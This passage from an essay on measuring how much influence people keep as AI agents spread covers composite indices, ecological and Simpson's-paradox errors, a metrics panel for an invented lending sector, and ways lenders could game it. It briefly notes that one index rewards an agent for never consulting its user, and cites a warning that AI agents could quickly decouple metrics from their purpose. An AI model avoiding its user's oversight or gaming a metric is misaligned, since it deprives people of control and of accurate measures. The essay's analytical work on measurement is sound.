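| Choices about distribution that people oversee | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Social time that people spend with people, not AI | 0.8 | 0.7 |
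| Diversity of AI-made culture relative to human culture | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Index | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The index can stay the same when people make less of the culture and spend less of their social time with one another, if AI systems produce more varied work. Human diversity is the denominator of the diversity part, so that part can rise because human culture has become more uniform. Sahoo acknowledges that the baseline would then need recalibrating. Citizens' assemblies would set the weights in each jurisdiction, so two countries with identical cultures could have different scores. In the scheme's favour, a sharp fall in any one part would trigger a regulatory review, whatever happens to the total.

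The name of an index is a poor guide to its use. For example, the Agentic Oversight Index in *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) subtracts a penalty for the human oversight an agent needs from the net value it delivers, so more oversight always lowers the score. That makes sense for a buyer who wants to save time, but an agent could score higher by never consulting its user.

The Collective Autonomy Index in *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) multiplies each AI agent's autonomy by its reach and averages the results. An agent's reach is its number of direct links to others, divided by the highest number any agent has. Suppose one agent has an autonomy of 0.9 and ten links. If it is the only agent counted, the index is 0.9. Adding nine simple agents with an autonomy of 0.1 and one link each reduces the index to (0.9 + 9 × 0.01)/10, or about 0.1, although the powerful agent can still do everything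 it could before.

Composite scores can still be useful for comparing countries if their publishers state the limits clearly. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) measures whether countries have policies and other arrangements for governing AI, and its methodology states that it doesn't assess whether they work. The index also had an independent statistical check of its weights and scoring. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), which is about AI agents that assist one person over time, recommends reporting agency on several dimensions instead of as a single score. The same advice suits a society, where influence can rise at one level while falling at another.

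### Errors in moving between levels

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for groups. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic example in 1950. American states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, yet immigrants were slightly more likely than other residents to be illiterate. The state pattern arose because immigrants tended to settle where more of the existing residents could read.

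The same thing could happen with AI and influence at work. Suppose a researcher tests whether each employee at two 100-person firms can get a decision changed.

| | Employees who use AI | AI users who can | Non-users who can | All employees who can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 80 | 40 of 80 (50%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 60% |
| Firm B | 20 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 30% |

Comparing the firms' totals suggests that AI gives employees more say. Inside each firm, the employees who use it have less.

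Inferring a group's influence from its members' influence is just as risky. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *I started with a workplace question*, raises the question of when individual dependence on AI adds up to a loss of institutional and societal influence. Individual scores alone aren't enough to determine this, because the combined effect depends on how people compete, coordinate and check one another.

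Even an average requires a choice of unit. V-Dem's 2025 report, quoted by the blogger himaginary (2025) in *専制主義の進んだ25年*, reported that democracy had fallen back to its 1985 level for the average person, but only to its 1996 level for the average country. Our World in Data explains that country averages count small and large countries equally, while population-weighted averages better reflect the typical person's experience. Both results are correct, and a headline that gave only one would mislead.

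Simpson's paradox is a more surprising error, in which a trend that appears in every group reverses in the combined data. Suppose three lenders handle all of a country's small-business loan applications, a million a year. Alder and Birch are traditional banks, and Cedar relies mainly on AI agents.

| Lender | Applications, year 1 | Decided by staff | Applications, year 2 | Decided by staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
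| Alder | 500,000 | 80% | 180,000 | 85% |
| Birch | 300,000 | 80% | 120,000 | 85% |
| Cedar | 200,000 | 10% | 700,000 | 15% |
| All three | 1,000,000 | 66% | 1,000,000 | 36% |

The share that staff decide rises by 5 percentage points at every lender and falls by 30 points overall, because most applicants have moved to Cedar. If $w_i$ is lender $i$'s share of applications and $h_i$ is the fraction its staff decide, the change splits exactly into two parts:

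$$\Delta H=\sum_i \bar{w}_i\,\Delta h_i+\sum_i \bar{h}_i\,\Delta w_i$$

A bar marks the average of the two years. The first part, from changes within the lenders, is +5 points. The second, from applicants moving between them, is −35 points.

A regulator who inspected the lenders one at a time would find three improvements. Something similar has happened with labour's share of income in American manufacturing. The economists Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent found in 2021 that this share fell from 62 to 41 per cent between 1967 and 2012, while the share at the typical factory rose by about 3 percentage points. Production had shifted to factories that paid out less of their income to workers.

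### A panel for one sector

A small panel can avoid these errors by giving each unit its own figure and never adding them up. Beside each figure, the publisher should state the rule for crediting influence and show what a reasonable rival rule would give. The invented lending sector might have this panel:

| Unit and figure | Main rule | Year 1 → year 2 | Rival rule | Year 1 → year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
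| Persons: how much contesting a wrong refusal raises the chance of reversing it | Count what applicants achieve with AI assistants | 35 → 40 points | Count only what they achieve without them | 30 → 15 points |
| Institutions: effective number of independent lenders | A shareholder needs over 50% to control a lender | 2.6 → 1.9 | Over 20% is enough | 1.5 → 1.7 |
| Humanity: human share of influence over loan decisions | Credit agents' decisions to people as far as they follow people's changed wishes | 92% → 84% | Credit only decisions by staff | 66% → 36% |

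The figures for individuals come from a trial. Researchers find volunteers whose sound applications a lender has refused, and randomly choose which of them contest the refusal. In year 2, lenders reverse 45 per cent of refusals contested with an assistant, 20 per cent of those contested without one, and 5 per cent of those not contested. Subtracting the 5 per cent that lenders reverse anyway leaves 40 percentage points with an assistant and 15 without. Applicants therefore have more influence than before when their assistants work, but only half as much as before when they don't.

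For institutions, the effective number in year 2 is 1/(0.18² + 0.12² + 0.70²), or 1.9. But an investment fund owns 30 per cent of both Alder and Birch, so under the 20 per cent rule the two count as one lender with 80 per cent of the market in year 1. Counted that way, Cedar's growth makes the sector slightly less concentrated. The publisher therefore can't claim that concentration has risen without defending a rule about control.

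If tests show that the agents' decisions follow a change in their directors' wishes 75 per cent of the time, humanity's share in year 2 is 36 + 0.75 × 64 = 84 per cent. A third rule, which credits people with everything they authorised, gives 100 per cent in both years. Humanity's share does not rise under any of the three rules, and that finding is firmer than any of the percentages.

A full report would need more than three figures. It would give the effective number of people beside the human share, to show how concentrated influence is, and would list each lender's indicators of internal control in an appendix.

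### How lenders would game the panel

Once regulators attach consequences to the panel, lenders will try to improve the figures without giving anyone more influence. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The paper warns that AI agents could separate a metric from its purpose very quickly.

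Cedar could split into two equal companies and keep 49 per cent of each. Under the 50 per cent rule, the effective number of lenders would rise from 1.9 to 3.4. Under the 20 per cent rule it would stay at 1.7, so the sudden gap between the two figures would reveal the manoeuvre. Identical changes in both companies' lending terms on the same day would be further evidence.

Cedar could also hire clerks to click "approve" on the agents' recommendations. If that raised its staff-decided share from 15 to 60 per cent, the figure for the whole sector would rise from 36 to 68 per cent, and the main human share from 84 to 92. Auditors could expose this by planting applications that the clerks ought to flag, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests. One reader replied that such tests focus on expected failures and can miss incentives that stop supervisors from acting on what they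 notice. Auditors should also check what happened after a clerk raised a problem.

A lender could distort the trial of refused applicants by recognising the volunteers and treating them generously. Their success rate would then be higher than that of similar customers in the lender's ordinary records. A lender could also wrongly refuse more applications, then readily reverse those decisions when applicants complain. This would raise both the applicants' measured influence and the number of wrong refusals, so the publisher should print the two figures together.

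The simplest trick is to move business outside what the panel measures. If Cedar renamed half its loans "instalment plans", they might no longer meet the panel's definition of lending, and the remaining sector would look more human. Total lending in the panel would then fall, but businesses' debts in the national accounts would not.
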